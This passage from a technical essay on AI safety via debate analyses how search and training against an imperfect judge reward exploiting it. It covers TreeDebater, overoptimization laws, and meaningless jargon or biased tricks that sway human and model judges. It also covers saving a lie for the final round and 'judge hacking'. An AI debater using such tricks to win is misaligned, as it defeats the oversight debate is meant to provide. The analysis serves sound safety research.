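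Before the debate, a language model builds a rehearsal tree. It proposes several main claims, writes counterarguments to each, replies to those counterarguments, and so on to a fixed depth. With three responses to every argument and three levels, each main claim requires $3+9+27=39$ arguments, plus a search for evidence for each.

Write $x^0$ for the main claim, $x^1$ for a counterargument, $x^2$ for a reply to it, and so on. The models give a support score $r_s$ and an attack score $r_a$. An argument's own strength is

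$$f_0(x^l)=\begin{cases} r_s(x^0,\text{side}) & l=0\\ r_a(x^1,x^0) & l=1\\ \tfrac12\big(r_a(x^l,x^{l-1})+r_s(x^l,x^{l-2})\big) & l\ge2.\end{cases}$$

From the third level on, an argument thus gets credit both for attacking the opponent's last point and for supporting its own side's previous one. Looking $k$ moves ahead, its strength is

$$f_k(x^l)=f_0(x^l)-\gamma\max_{x^{l+1}} f_{k-1}(x^{l+1}).$$

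The maximum is over the prepared responses, on the assumption that the opponent picks the strongest. The decay factor $\gamma$ shrinks the effect of later moves, because a debater may choose to stop responding. TreeDebater sets $k$ to the number of remaining speeches in which a side can act, which is 3 for the side that opens the debate.

In this example, the motion is that a city should keep its speed cameras. The scores are invented and lie between 0 and 1, and $\gamma=0.8$. Claim A is that accidents fell after the cameras went up. Claim B is that the fines pay for safer crossings.

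| | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the claim alone | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Strongest counterargument | the road was closed: 0.80 | the sums are small: 0.40 |
| Best reply to it | the figures allow for that: 0.30 | they paid for two crossings: 0.60 |
| One move ahead, $f_1$ | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Two moves ahead, $f_2$ | 0.45 | 0.66 |

For Claim A, the reply reduces the counterargument's strength to $0.80-0.8\times0.30=0.56$, so the claim's strength is $0.90-0.8\times0.56\approx0.45$. For Claim B, the reply reduces the counterargument's strength to $0.40-0.8\times0.60=-0.08$, so the claim's strength is $0.60+0.064\approx0.66$. The rehearsal reverses the original ranking, and B becomes the recommended claim.

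The result is sensitive to $\gamma$, and A comes out ahead again if $\gamma$ is below about 0.54. The formula also credits B for an attack that would backfire, raising B's score above the 0.60 it had with no opposition. A sensible opponent would not make that attack. Replacing negative values with zero would account for this and keep B at 0.60.

The scores depend on the imagined opponent, as rollouts do. Suppose the language model never generates the road closure as an attack, and the strongest attack on Claim A is that the sample is small, with a strength of 0.30 and a reply worth 0.60. Then A scores $0.90-0.8\times(0.30-0.48)\approx1.04$, so the rehearsal would make a false claim look stronger. Because the scoring models compare arguments in pairs, they may also fail to detect that a dull remark about raw counts settles the whole exchange.

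**The debate flow tree.** TreeDebater keeps one tree for each side's claims. After every speech, it adds new claims, attaches attacks to the claims they target, marks those claims as attacked, and counts how often each point has come up. These counts record the real debate, unlike the visit counts in MCTS. It then uses the trees to list its possible next moves: propose a claim, reinforce one, attack one of the opponent's, or rebut an attack. It matches each move to similar arguments in the rehearsal trees and passes them, with their strength scores, to the language model that writes the speech. The scores are advisory, and the language model allocates words among the points. A simulated audience, given examples from human debates, then suggests revisions, and a separate component adjusts the speech to fit the time limit.

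Wang, Ye and colleagues compared TreeDebater with Agent4Debate, an earlier system that divides the work among several language-model agents. Both systems ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash in one set of tests and on DeepSeek-V3 in the other. In the more controlled comparison, people heard the same debate up to some point, then two versions of the next speech.

| | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness out of 5, TreeDebater | 3.69 | 4.01 |
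| Persuasiveness out of 5, Agent4Debate | 3.54 | 3.47 |
| TreeDebater preferred / tie / Agent4Debate preferred | 27 / 16 / 17 | 33 / 20 / 13 |

A sign test excluding ties gives $p\approx0.17$ for Gemini and $p\approx0.005$ for DeepSeek, so only the DeepSeek result is clearly more than chance.

The full debates covered just four motions with Gemini and seven with DeepSeek. The systems debated each motion twice, swapping sides, with three listeners per debate. With Gemini, 46% of votes shifted towards TreeDebater and 13% towards Agent4Debate. With DeepSeek, the figures were 40% and 30%, and listeners rated TreeDebater's rebuttals and closings slightly lower than Agent4Debate's. On four of the seven DeepSeek motions, the same side won regardless of which system argued for it, which suggests that listeners' own views often decided the result.

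The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the trees. Agent4Debate kept its closing speech within the time limit only 13.5% of the time with Gemini and 5.8% with DeepSeek, and the researchers cut off whatever ran over. TreeDebater always finished on time, so some of its advantage may come from having complete speeches. When the researchers removed the flow trees, TreeDebater's rebuttals used a less varied mix of attacks and defences, but this does not measure how much the trees contributed to persuasion.

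More than half of the possible actions in the debates had a match in the rehearsal trees. This is encouraging for planning ahead, but the opponent ran on the same language model as the rehearsal, which should make its arguments easier to predict. The experiment gives some evidence that rehearsing replies makes speeches more persuasive. It gives no evidence on whether rehearsal exposes false claims, because the motions were matters of opinion, such as whether couples should split the cost of dates.

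### When both debaters speak at once

TreeDebater's formula, like the search in Go, assumes that each side sees the other's move before responding. In some forms of debate, the two sides write their speeches for a round at the same time, so backing up values as if they took turns gives the wrong answer.

Suppose Alice can press her accident figures or her point about the fines, and Bob has to prepare a rebuttal to one of them without knowing which she will choose. His chances of winning are:

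| | Alice presses the accidents | Alice presses the fines |
|---|---|---|
| Bob rebuts the accidents | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bob rebuts the fines | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the search lets Alice see Bob's speech first, she always avoids his rebuttal and he gets 0.2. If it lets Bob see hers first, she chooses the fines and he gets 0.6. With simultaneous speeches, Bob can guarantee himself at most 0.44, by rebutting the accidents with probability 0.4 and the fines with probability 0.6.

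The search therefore has to estimate a value for each pair of speeches and solve for the best probabilities, instead of taking one side's maximum and then the other's minimum. Training also has to preserve those probabilities, because lowering the temperature until Bob always makes the more common choice would let Alice predict him and bring his chance back down to 0.2.

Simultaneous speeches also delay refutations by a round. If Alice invents a new fact in the last round, Bob can't answer it, so any accurate value function will assign a high value to saving the lie until then. A final round that allows no new claims, or a last reply for the other side, would remove that advantage.

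## What search does to errors in the judge

Rollouts, value networks and the judge's own confidence all depend on the judge's verdicts, some of which are wrong. *Judge noise* is random error, so the judge might decide the other way if it read the same transcript again. *Judge bias* is systematic error, such as a tendency to favour the debater who uses technical language. Repeated verdicts can correct for noise but not for bias. A search keeps the moves with the highest scores, so it tends to keep moves that the judge has overrated through either kind of error.

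A single wrong verdict doesn't show which kind of error produced it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) separates the two for a bias called fallacy oversight, the failure to notice flawed reasoning. The test inserts a flaw that ought to change the judge's verdict. Let $b$ be the share of flaws the judge overlooks, and $r$ the probability that chance reverses a verdict. The verdict stays the same if the judge overlooks the flaw and chance does nothing, or if the judge notices the flaw and chance reverses the verdict again. The share $S$ of unchanged verdicts is therefore

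$$S=b(1-r)+(1-b)r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\frac{S-r}{1-2r}.$$

If a judge keeps its verdict on 30% of flawed responses and contradicts itself on 10% of unchanged ones, it overlooks 25% of flaws. In the paper's results, $S-r$ ranged from 1 to 12 percentage points.

Judges can disagree much more than that. The AI jury in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions, and the researchers chose not to base their main findings on it.

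### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose the search has 32 replies for Bob, each of which really wins half the time, and spreads 800 simulations evenly over them. Each reply gets 25 yes-or-no verdicts, so the share it wins has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/25}=0.1$. On average, the highest of 32 independent scores lies about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean:

$$0.5+2.07\times0.1\approx0.71.$$

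The top reply appears to win 71% of the time, even though all the replies are equally good. Averaging eight scores per reply cuts the standard deviation to about 0.035 and the top score to about 0.57, but it takes 6,400 verdicts per turn.

Telling a slightly better reply from the rest takes more still. If one reply wins 55% of the time and another 50%, and each gets $n$ verdicts, the standard error of the difference is

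$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45+0.5\times0.5}{n}}.$$

For the gap of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, $n$ has to be about 800. For all 32 replies, that makes 25,600 verdicts.

A real search gives more simulations to replies that score well, because the PUCT rule favors them. A lucky reply's average therefore falls back as verdicts accumulate, while an unlucky reply gets fewer chances to recover. A reply with a true win rate of 55% will lose its first three verdicts about 9% of the time, and the search may then run many simulations before trying it again.

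Still, noise of this kind wastes the search's effort without making its choices worse than random ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a simple case. If true values $X$ with mean $\mu$ and errors $Z$ with mean zero are independent and normally distributed, a move that scores $\hat x$ has an expected true value of

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat x]=\mu+(\hat x-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

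Suppose the true winning chances of Bob's replies vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the noise in the judge's scores has a standard deviation of 0.1. True differences between replies then account for a fraction 0.2 of the variance in scores. The top reply scores about 0.73 but wins only about 55% of the time. Averaging eight scores per reply raises the win rate to 58%, and a judge without noise would raise it to 60%. In this model a higher score always means a higher expected value, so more search never makes the chosen reply worse on average.

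### Why the maximum and the minimum don't cancel

In a two-player tree, Bob's maximum inflates the scores and Alice's minimum deflates them, but the two effects generally don't cancel because they are rarely the same size. Suppose every line of the debate really gives Bob a 50% chance and each score again has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Bob's replies | Alice's answers to each | Average estimate of Bob's chance |
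|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.61 |

In the tree with eight options for each side, the lowest score Alice can reach after a given reply from Bob averages 0.36. These minimum scores vary less than the original scores, so Bob's choice among eight of them raises the score by less than Alice's choices lowered it. In the other tree, Bob chooses among many replies and Alice has very few answers, so his choice affects the score more than hers.

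Even if the numbers of candidates made the two effects balance, chance would still determine which move was chosen. Bob's top reply would be the one after which the judge happened to give Alice's best answer an unusually low score.

MCTS averages many results below each move, which reduces errors if they are independent, but bias makes them correlated. For example, if a piece of jargon in Bob's speech impresses the judge, every verdict on a debate that contains the speech may have the same error.

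### Finding the judge's weak points

In the speed-camera debate, suppose Alice can say that her figures are "normalised under the standard exposure model". The phrase means nothing, but speeches containing it win 90% of the time, and her policy produces something like it in one speech out of 100. It appears among 32 candidates 28% of the time and among 300 candidates 95% of the time. Whenever it appears, it gets the top score, and further verdicts only confirm that score. The arithmetic is the same for a rare refutation, because the search ranks speeches only by the judge's verdicts.

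People have weak points like this. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of them, they rewrote one side's later speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or anchoring (exploiting people's tendency to stick to the first information they receive). They did this equally often for the true and the false side. Each of 369 people then judged one debate. The rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the separate tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

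Liu and colleagues in effect ran a small search to make these debates. They regenerated each manipulated debate until at least one of six language models moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Tricks selected because they swayed model judges therefore also worked on people, but the study did not include unselected tricks for comparison, so it does not show how much the selection contributed.

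Some errors favour one side even when nobody is trying to cause them. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges accepted a wrong answer in about 60–65% of their mistakes. Such a judge would give Alice an advantage whenever she proposes an answer and Bob criticises it. Training can exploit this leniency without any search. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes self-play that exploited leniency in a model's own verdicts.

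### Overoptimization

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a policy optimises harder against an imperfect judge. To avoid paying for human labels, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the ground truth. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model's preferences between pairs of texts. They then optimised texts for a proxy's score and checked the gold score.

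Their measure of optimisation was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new policy $\pi$ with the original $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

For best-of-N, which samples $N$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, they used the formula

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The formula comes from ranking all the policy's outputs by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Keeping the best of $N$ multiplies the probability density at rank $u$ by $Nu^{N-1}$, and the formula is the average logarithm of that factor under the new policy. It gives 2.5 nats for 32 candidates and 10 nats for 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. For example, if a debater always wrote the same speech, choosing among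 32 copies would change nothing and the true divergence would be zero.

With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-N curve rises, peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gain is 0.80 with 8 candidates, reaches its peak of 1.00 with about 148, and is back down to 0.66 with 60,000. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

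The simple noise model above can't explain the fall, since it implies that the gold score always rises with the proxy's. Gao and colleagues concluded that the noise must have had a different distribution or that there was another kind of error. Systematic weak points in the proxy would be enough to explain the fall.

A debate search could reach high KL divergence quickly, because the divergence from each turn adds up. Choosing the best of 32 speeches at each of four turns gives at most $4\times2.5=10$ nats, about as much as choosing the best of 60,000 once. This comparison is rough. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, since reinforcement learning had a much higher divergence than best-of-N for the same gain.

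Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much optimisation a given amount of training data can support. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any one prompt makes a fraction $p$ of them relevant. The policy learns about rewards from $M$ pairwise comparisons and may diverge from the original policy by at most $K$. Its expected gain is then at most

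$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. A small $K$ limits how far the policy can shift towards good responses, and a small $M$ limits how many responses it has any information about. Aouad and colleagues recommend a $K$ of around $\log(pM)$, because a larger $K$ risks overoptimizing. If $p=0.001$ and $M=300{,}000$, that is 5.7 nats, or best-of-N with roughly 800 candidates. Doubling the recommended $K$ to 11.4 nats would take 90 million comparisons. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, their law explained 97–99% of the variation in performance.

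In debate, the comparisons would be the human verdicts used to train the model that stands in for the human judge. The law covers errors from having too few comparisons. It assumes that comparisons are noisy but favour the better response on average. If people consistently preferred jargon, more of their verdicts would train the stand-in to favour it too.

### When more search gives worse answers

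More recent studies found similar declines in mathematical reasoning, where a learned *verifier* scores partial solutions and the search continues from the highest-scoring ones. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), one such search beat repeated sampling by more than 20% when each method produced a single solution. Its lead shrank as the number of solutions grew, and it eventually fell behind. Generating more candidates at each step didn't help and sometimes lowered performance. The search also helped less on hard problems, which are the main reason to use search, than on moderately difficult ones.

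*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) tested beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions (the width) at each step. On two test sets unlike the verifier's training data, accuracy began to fall at a width of about five for OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and about three for SciQA, a set of science questions. Accuracy therefore fell even in small searches, though each test used only 100 problems.

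*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) explains how search can amplify errors in the judge. One badly overrated partial solution can mislead a search that keeps only the best, and each extra candidate scored makes such an error more likely. Keeping several candidates reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The errors also accumulate with depth. For example, if each selection has a 5% chance of discarding every sound partial solution, a search with eight selections has a 34% chance of losing them all. The paper acknowledges that MCTS can help by separating good moves from bad ones more clearly, but argues that repeated selection would still amplify any remaining overrating.

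The researchers could see these declines because they had the correct answers. In a debate about a question nobody can check, they would see only the judge's scores, which would keep rising.

### Repeated votes and juries

Averaging is the obvious remedy for noise. Irving and colleagues used it in the MNIST game, where they averaged over random seeds. The benefit depends on how independent the errors are. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation $\rho$ between the errors of votes from the same model. On one benchmark, it was 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models. A standard formula says that $k$ votes with correlation $\rho$ are worth

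$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Eight votes are thus worth about 1.4 at $\rho=0.66$ and 1.03 at $\rho=0.97$. If the scores of Bob's 32 replies had errors with a correlation of 0.66, averaging eight per reply would lower the top score from 0.71 to 0.67, well short of the 0.57 that independent errors allow.

A model that always returns the same verdict on the same text has no noise, so asking it again achieves nothing, but changing the presentation can still reveal some of its errors. In the same study, swapping the order of two answers reversed the verdicts of the smallest Qwen3 model 32% of the time and those of the MiniMax models 12–15% of the time. The stronger judges were less biased, but all showed some bias.

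A jury of different models should share fewer errors than one model voting repeatedly, but the overlap can be large. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that in 82 of 83 cases where a judging model called Jev was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. None of the three juries in the study was significantly more accurate than its best single judge on any test set. Mistakes in the labels could account for some of the agreement, but a search would be rewarded just as much for exploiting an error the judges share as for exploiting one unique to a single judge.

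The way a jury combines its scores also matters. According to *RoPoLL*, one corrupted judge can shift an ordinary average by any amount, whereas a robust average can tolerate corruption in up to half the jury. This helps when one judge malfunctions or is fooled by a trick that doesn't fool the others, but not when the same trick fools most of them.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata examine the problem for debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. They argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk, but warn that voting would not remove biases the jurors share. They also stress the worst case, in which debaters can steer towards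 whichever claims the judges get wrong.

### People and weaker models as judges

Carro and colleagues tested some of these ideas with 507 people and a range of language models. The debates covered 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each giving three speeches of at most 100 words. Judges chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate.

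| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Group of people, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

All these changes were statistically significant except Claude Sonnet 4's. People did not improve in consultancy, where they heard from only one side (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

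The table doesn't compare people and models on equal terms. The researchers balanced the human sample so that about half the participants began with a relevant false belief, while the models probably knew many of the facts from their training data and had less room to improve. Other experiments instructed models to hold false beliefs, but the resulting errors may reflect how well models follow instructions more than how they judge. The voting results for people come from regrouping individual verdicts, not from a separate experiment.

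Adding more models to a jury did not reliably improve its accuracy. Majority votes were correct 53.8% of the time with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and 56.3% with seven, a difference well within chance. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member juries of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of juries of seven identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In three-member juries of identical models, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. The diverse juries also had different assigned personas, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models alone. Carro and colleagues did not test simple voting in diverse juries, the arrangement that would be easiest to run in a search.

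The debaters in this study did not search and were not trained to win, so its results describe average arguments rather than ones selected to exploit the judge. The results still suggest a practical problem for search, because debate helped people more consistently than it helped models, and a search that needs 25,600 verdicts for one turn has to get nearly all of them from a model.

### Stopping early and staying near the policy

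A smaller search has fewer chances to find the judge's weak points. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the judge's score doesn't show when true quality has peaked. A trainer could find the peak on questions with known answers, but it may come at a different search size on the questions that matter. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, for instance, a width of four would have been too large for one of the two unfamiliar test sets and acceptable for the other.

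Another option is to let the search run but penalise moves that are unlikely under the original policy. With a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best policy is

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{v(a)/\lambda},$$

where $v(a)$ is the judge's score for move $a$. Suppose the complete speed-camera refutation has a probability of one in 10,000 and always wins, while everything else wins 5% of the time. With $\lambda=0.1$, its probability rises to 57%. With $\lambda=0.2$, it reaches only 1.1%. A meaningless phrase with the same initial probability and score would rise by exactly as much. The penalty therefore protects against rare tricks only to the extent that it also suppresses rare refutations.

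In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and acted much like early stopping, although they cautioned that this could depend on their settings. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) found that heavy random search against one automatic score made generated images less varied, and that searching only near the initial samples reduced the problem somewhat.

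A *quantilizer* limits search by choosing at random from the top fraction $q$ of moves instead of taking the best, so no move's probability can rise by more than a factor of $1/q$. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* used quantilizers to vary the strength of players in its pixel game. With a fixed judge and no opponent, the player's claims became less accurate as it chose its evidence more aggressively. Between random choice and perfect play, accuracy dropped by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points across six versions of the image datasets. Choosing evidence at random was therefore the safest setting, but it would hardly work in a debate about a traffic report.

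### An opponent who exposes the trick

Adding an opponent to the pixel game removed most of the damage. When both sides played perfectly, the judge's accuracy was between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above its level with random evidence. According to the post, the opponent kept the first player away from the rare combinations of cells that fooled the judge. If so, the opponent helped more by limiting exploitation than by providing new insight, which would explain why it added little once the judges were trained on the game itself.

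In the speed-camera debate, Bob could answer Alice's jargon by pointing out that no "standard exposure model" exists. Suppose Alice wins 90% of the time with the phrase if Bob lets it pass, 20% if he exposes it, and 60% with her best honest argument. If Bob exposes the phrase in a share $e$ of the simulated continuations, the phrase has a value of $0.9-0.7e$, so the honest argument has a higher value once $e$ exceeds 43%. A deeper search makes Alice more likely to find the phrase, but it also gives Bob more chances to find his reply.

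Some evidence from language models supports this. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, its verdicts stayed more accurate during training with a critic than without one, and a reply to the critic helped further. An earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* reported that when debate helped, it was mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers, and that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the rewritten version, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

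A weak judge may not recognise that a debater has exposed a trick, and it may believe a false accusation that an honest debater is using one. Some flaws might also leave the opponent unable to respond, as when a phrase makes a model ignore everything after it. Liu and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish how well people would respond to having a trick exposed, because the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged and nobody pointed out the manipulation.

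*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes debate rules that resist judge errors. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, and nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob, trying to refute her, may alter some of the judge's answers. A case that survives these alterations can't depend on a handful of the judge's mistakes. But some true claims depend on a single judgment, such as how to read one footnote, and Bob could defeat them by altering that answer.

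## Training the debater on the results of search

A finished search leaves a tree of candidate speeches, with their visit counts, their values and the replies explored. Distillation trains the policy on only part of this record, and which part it uses determines what the debater can later do without searching. In the earlier drug debate, for example, 100 simulations gave 25 visits to rebuttal A (the manufacturer paid for the trial) and 75 to rebuttal B (more patients returned to hospital). The average value for Bob was about 0.32 for A and 0.50 for B.

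### What to keep from a search

The simplest target is the most visited speech, $a^*$. After the transcript $s$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{best}}=-\log p(a^*\mid s)=-\sum_t\log p(a^*_t\mid s,a^*_{<t}),$$

where $a^*_t$ is the speech's $t$-th token and $a^*_{<t}$ the tokens before it. Bob learns to make rebuttal B, but the loss ignores how close A came. A search that split its visits 51 to 49 would teach him exactly the same thing.

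Training on visit shares, with the cross-entropy loss from the AlphaZero loop, keeps the ranking of the candidates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same loss for reasoning steps instead of board moves. The shares don't show whether Bob is winning, since a 75 to 25 split can occur in good or bad positions. They also add up to 1 over the sampled candidates, so every speech the search did not sample gets a target of zero, and training can make an unsampled refutation even rarer.

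A *preference pair* consists of a better speech $a^+$ and a worse one $a^-$ from the same point in the debate. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(a^+\mid s)}{p_0(a^+\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{p(a^-\mid s)}{p_0(a^-\mid s)}\right).$$

Here $p_0$ is the policy before this training, $\sigma$ is the function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $p_0$. The pair records that B beat A but not by how much. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, training can lower the probability of both speeches, as long as A's falls further. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) collected pairs of reasoning steps from MCTS and trained on them with DPO over repeated rounds, following AlphaZero's example. Noisy values can put a pair in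 the wrong order, so *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* (2024) kept only pairs whose values differed by more than 0.7, a threshold that would exclude the pair of A and B.

AlphaZero trains its value function to predict the final result of the game, but the value target can also come from the search. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026), a robotics paper, uses the share $y$ of successful end points among those the search reached below a position. Apart from the weights it puts on different examples, its loss is the value term of the expert iteration loss, with $y$ in place of the final result $z$. This target suits a robot, which has no opponent. In debate, if nine of Alice's ten possible replies lose and the tenth wins, $y$ could be 0.9 for Bob even though he loses under best play. An average weighted by visits is safer,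 because the search returns more often to the tenth reply.

A value alone doesn't tell Bob which speech to make, but the trainer can use the values of his options to adjust the policy. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, do this by subtracting a baseline $b$, the average result of all finished attempts at the question. Leaving aside the clipping that limits each update, the loss for a move is in effect

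$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=-\,(Q(s,a)-b)\,\log p(a\mid s).$$

In the drug debate, $b$ is about 0.455, so training raises the probability of B and lowers that of A. This method keeps the size of the difference in value but ignores the visit counts, so it loses their protection against values that are high by chance.

The last option is to turn the search into text and train the model to write it. For Bob, the text might read: "If I raise the funding, she will cite the independent reanalysis. If I raise the readmissions, she can only say the increase was small." The loss is the same as for the best move, summed over the tokens of this text and the speech that follows. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned models this way on written searches for arithmetic and programming. Unlike the other targets, the text preserves the reasons for a choice. However, it has to leave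 out most of the tree, and the debater has to write something similar before each speech, which brings back some of the computation of searching.

### How quickly the loop amplifies a rare move

Suppose that a refutation has a probability of 0.1%, that the judge always recognises it, and that each round of training makes the policy match a best-of-32 search perfectly. The chance that 32 samples include the refutation is 3.15%, so this becomes its probability in the next round. After $k$ rounds it is

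$$p_k=1-(1-p_0)^{32^k}.$$

Three rounds thus have the same effect as choosing the best of $32^3=32{,}768$ speeches, but no search ever samples more than 32 at once.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation, perfect distillation | 0.1% | 3.15% | 64% | nearly 100% |
| Refutation, training covers a tenth of the distance | 0.1% | 0.41% | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| Meaningless phrase that fools the judge | 1% | 28% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

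The second row assumes that each round moves the policy only a tenth of the way towards the search's result. The refutation still becomes 54 times more common.

The third row shows Alice's invented "standard exposure model", assuming it gets the top score whenever it appears and nobody exposes it. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) makes the general point that the improved policy does at least as well as the old one from every position if the search knows the exact value of every move, but can do worse in reality if the values are approximate, even when it does better by the search's own measure.

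Perfect distillation also assumes that the policy has examples to learn from. If 10,000 training debates need the same kind of refutation, the first round samples 320,000 speeches and produces the refutation in about 315 of the debates, which could be enough for the policy to learn it.

If the starting probability is one in a billion, there is a 99.97% chance that none of the 320,000 samples contains the refutation. A policy can't imitate an example that isn't in its training data, so the loop never starts, even though the formula predicts a probability of 66% after six rounds ($32^6$ is a little over a billion). A 95% chance of at least one example requires a starting probability of about one in 107,000. Below that level, the trainer has to get the first examples from somewhere else, such as a stronger model, a person, or a prompt that asks for unusual objections.

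### Mathematics with known answers

In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of search and training at Microsoft Research Asia on 747,000 math problems with known final answers. Their main policy, based on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved problems one step at a time and wrote Python code for each step. The search kept only steps whose code ran. A finished solution scored $+1$ if its answer matched the known one and $-1$ otherwise.

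Guan and colleagues simulated at least 16 solutions per problem (eight in the first round), picked the two correct ones with the highest average step values, and trained the policy to reproduce them. This applies the best-move target to whole solutions. They also trained a scoring model on preference pairs of steps, because they considered the step values too noisy to use as exact targets. The final search solved 89.4% of the MATH test set with this scoring model, slightly more than the 88.2% it solved with one trained directly on the values.

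The table gives accuracy on MATH and on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American high-school competition.

| | MATH, no search | MATH, with search | AIME, no search | AIME, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | | 0% | |
| Round 1 | 69.6% | 75.2% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Round 2 | 73.6% | 86.6% | 10.0% | 43.3% |
| Round 3 | 75.8% | 87.0% | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| Round 4 | 78.4% | 89.4% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

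The policy improved in every round, but the search improved more, partly because the scoring model also improved. On MATH, the gap between the policy alone and the policy with search grew from 5.6 points to 11, so the trained policy, like AlphaGo Zero's network, remained much weaker without search.

Training on search data improved the policy more than training on ordinary samples. When Guan and colleagues trained the same base model on two correct solutions per problem, picked at random from the round-3 policy's output, it scored 72.4% on MATH. Training on the best of 32 samples, chosen by a trained scorer, gave 73.4%, and training on the search data gave 78.4%. The comparison is not quite even, because the search made up to 128 extra attempts at problems it had failed to solve. Feng and colleagues had found hardly any difference between search data and ordinary samples in their single round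 of training.

A separate model with 236 billion parameters also ran the first round of searches, and the small policy did not overtake it on MATH until round 3. Starting with a stronger model is one way around the problem of the missing first example, but it wouldn't be available to debaters that were already the strongest models.

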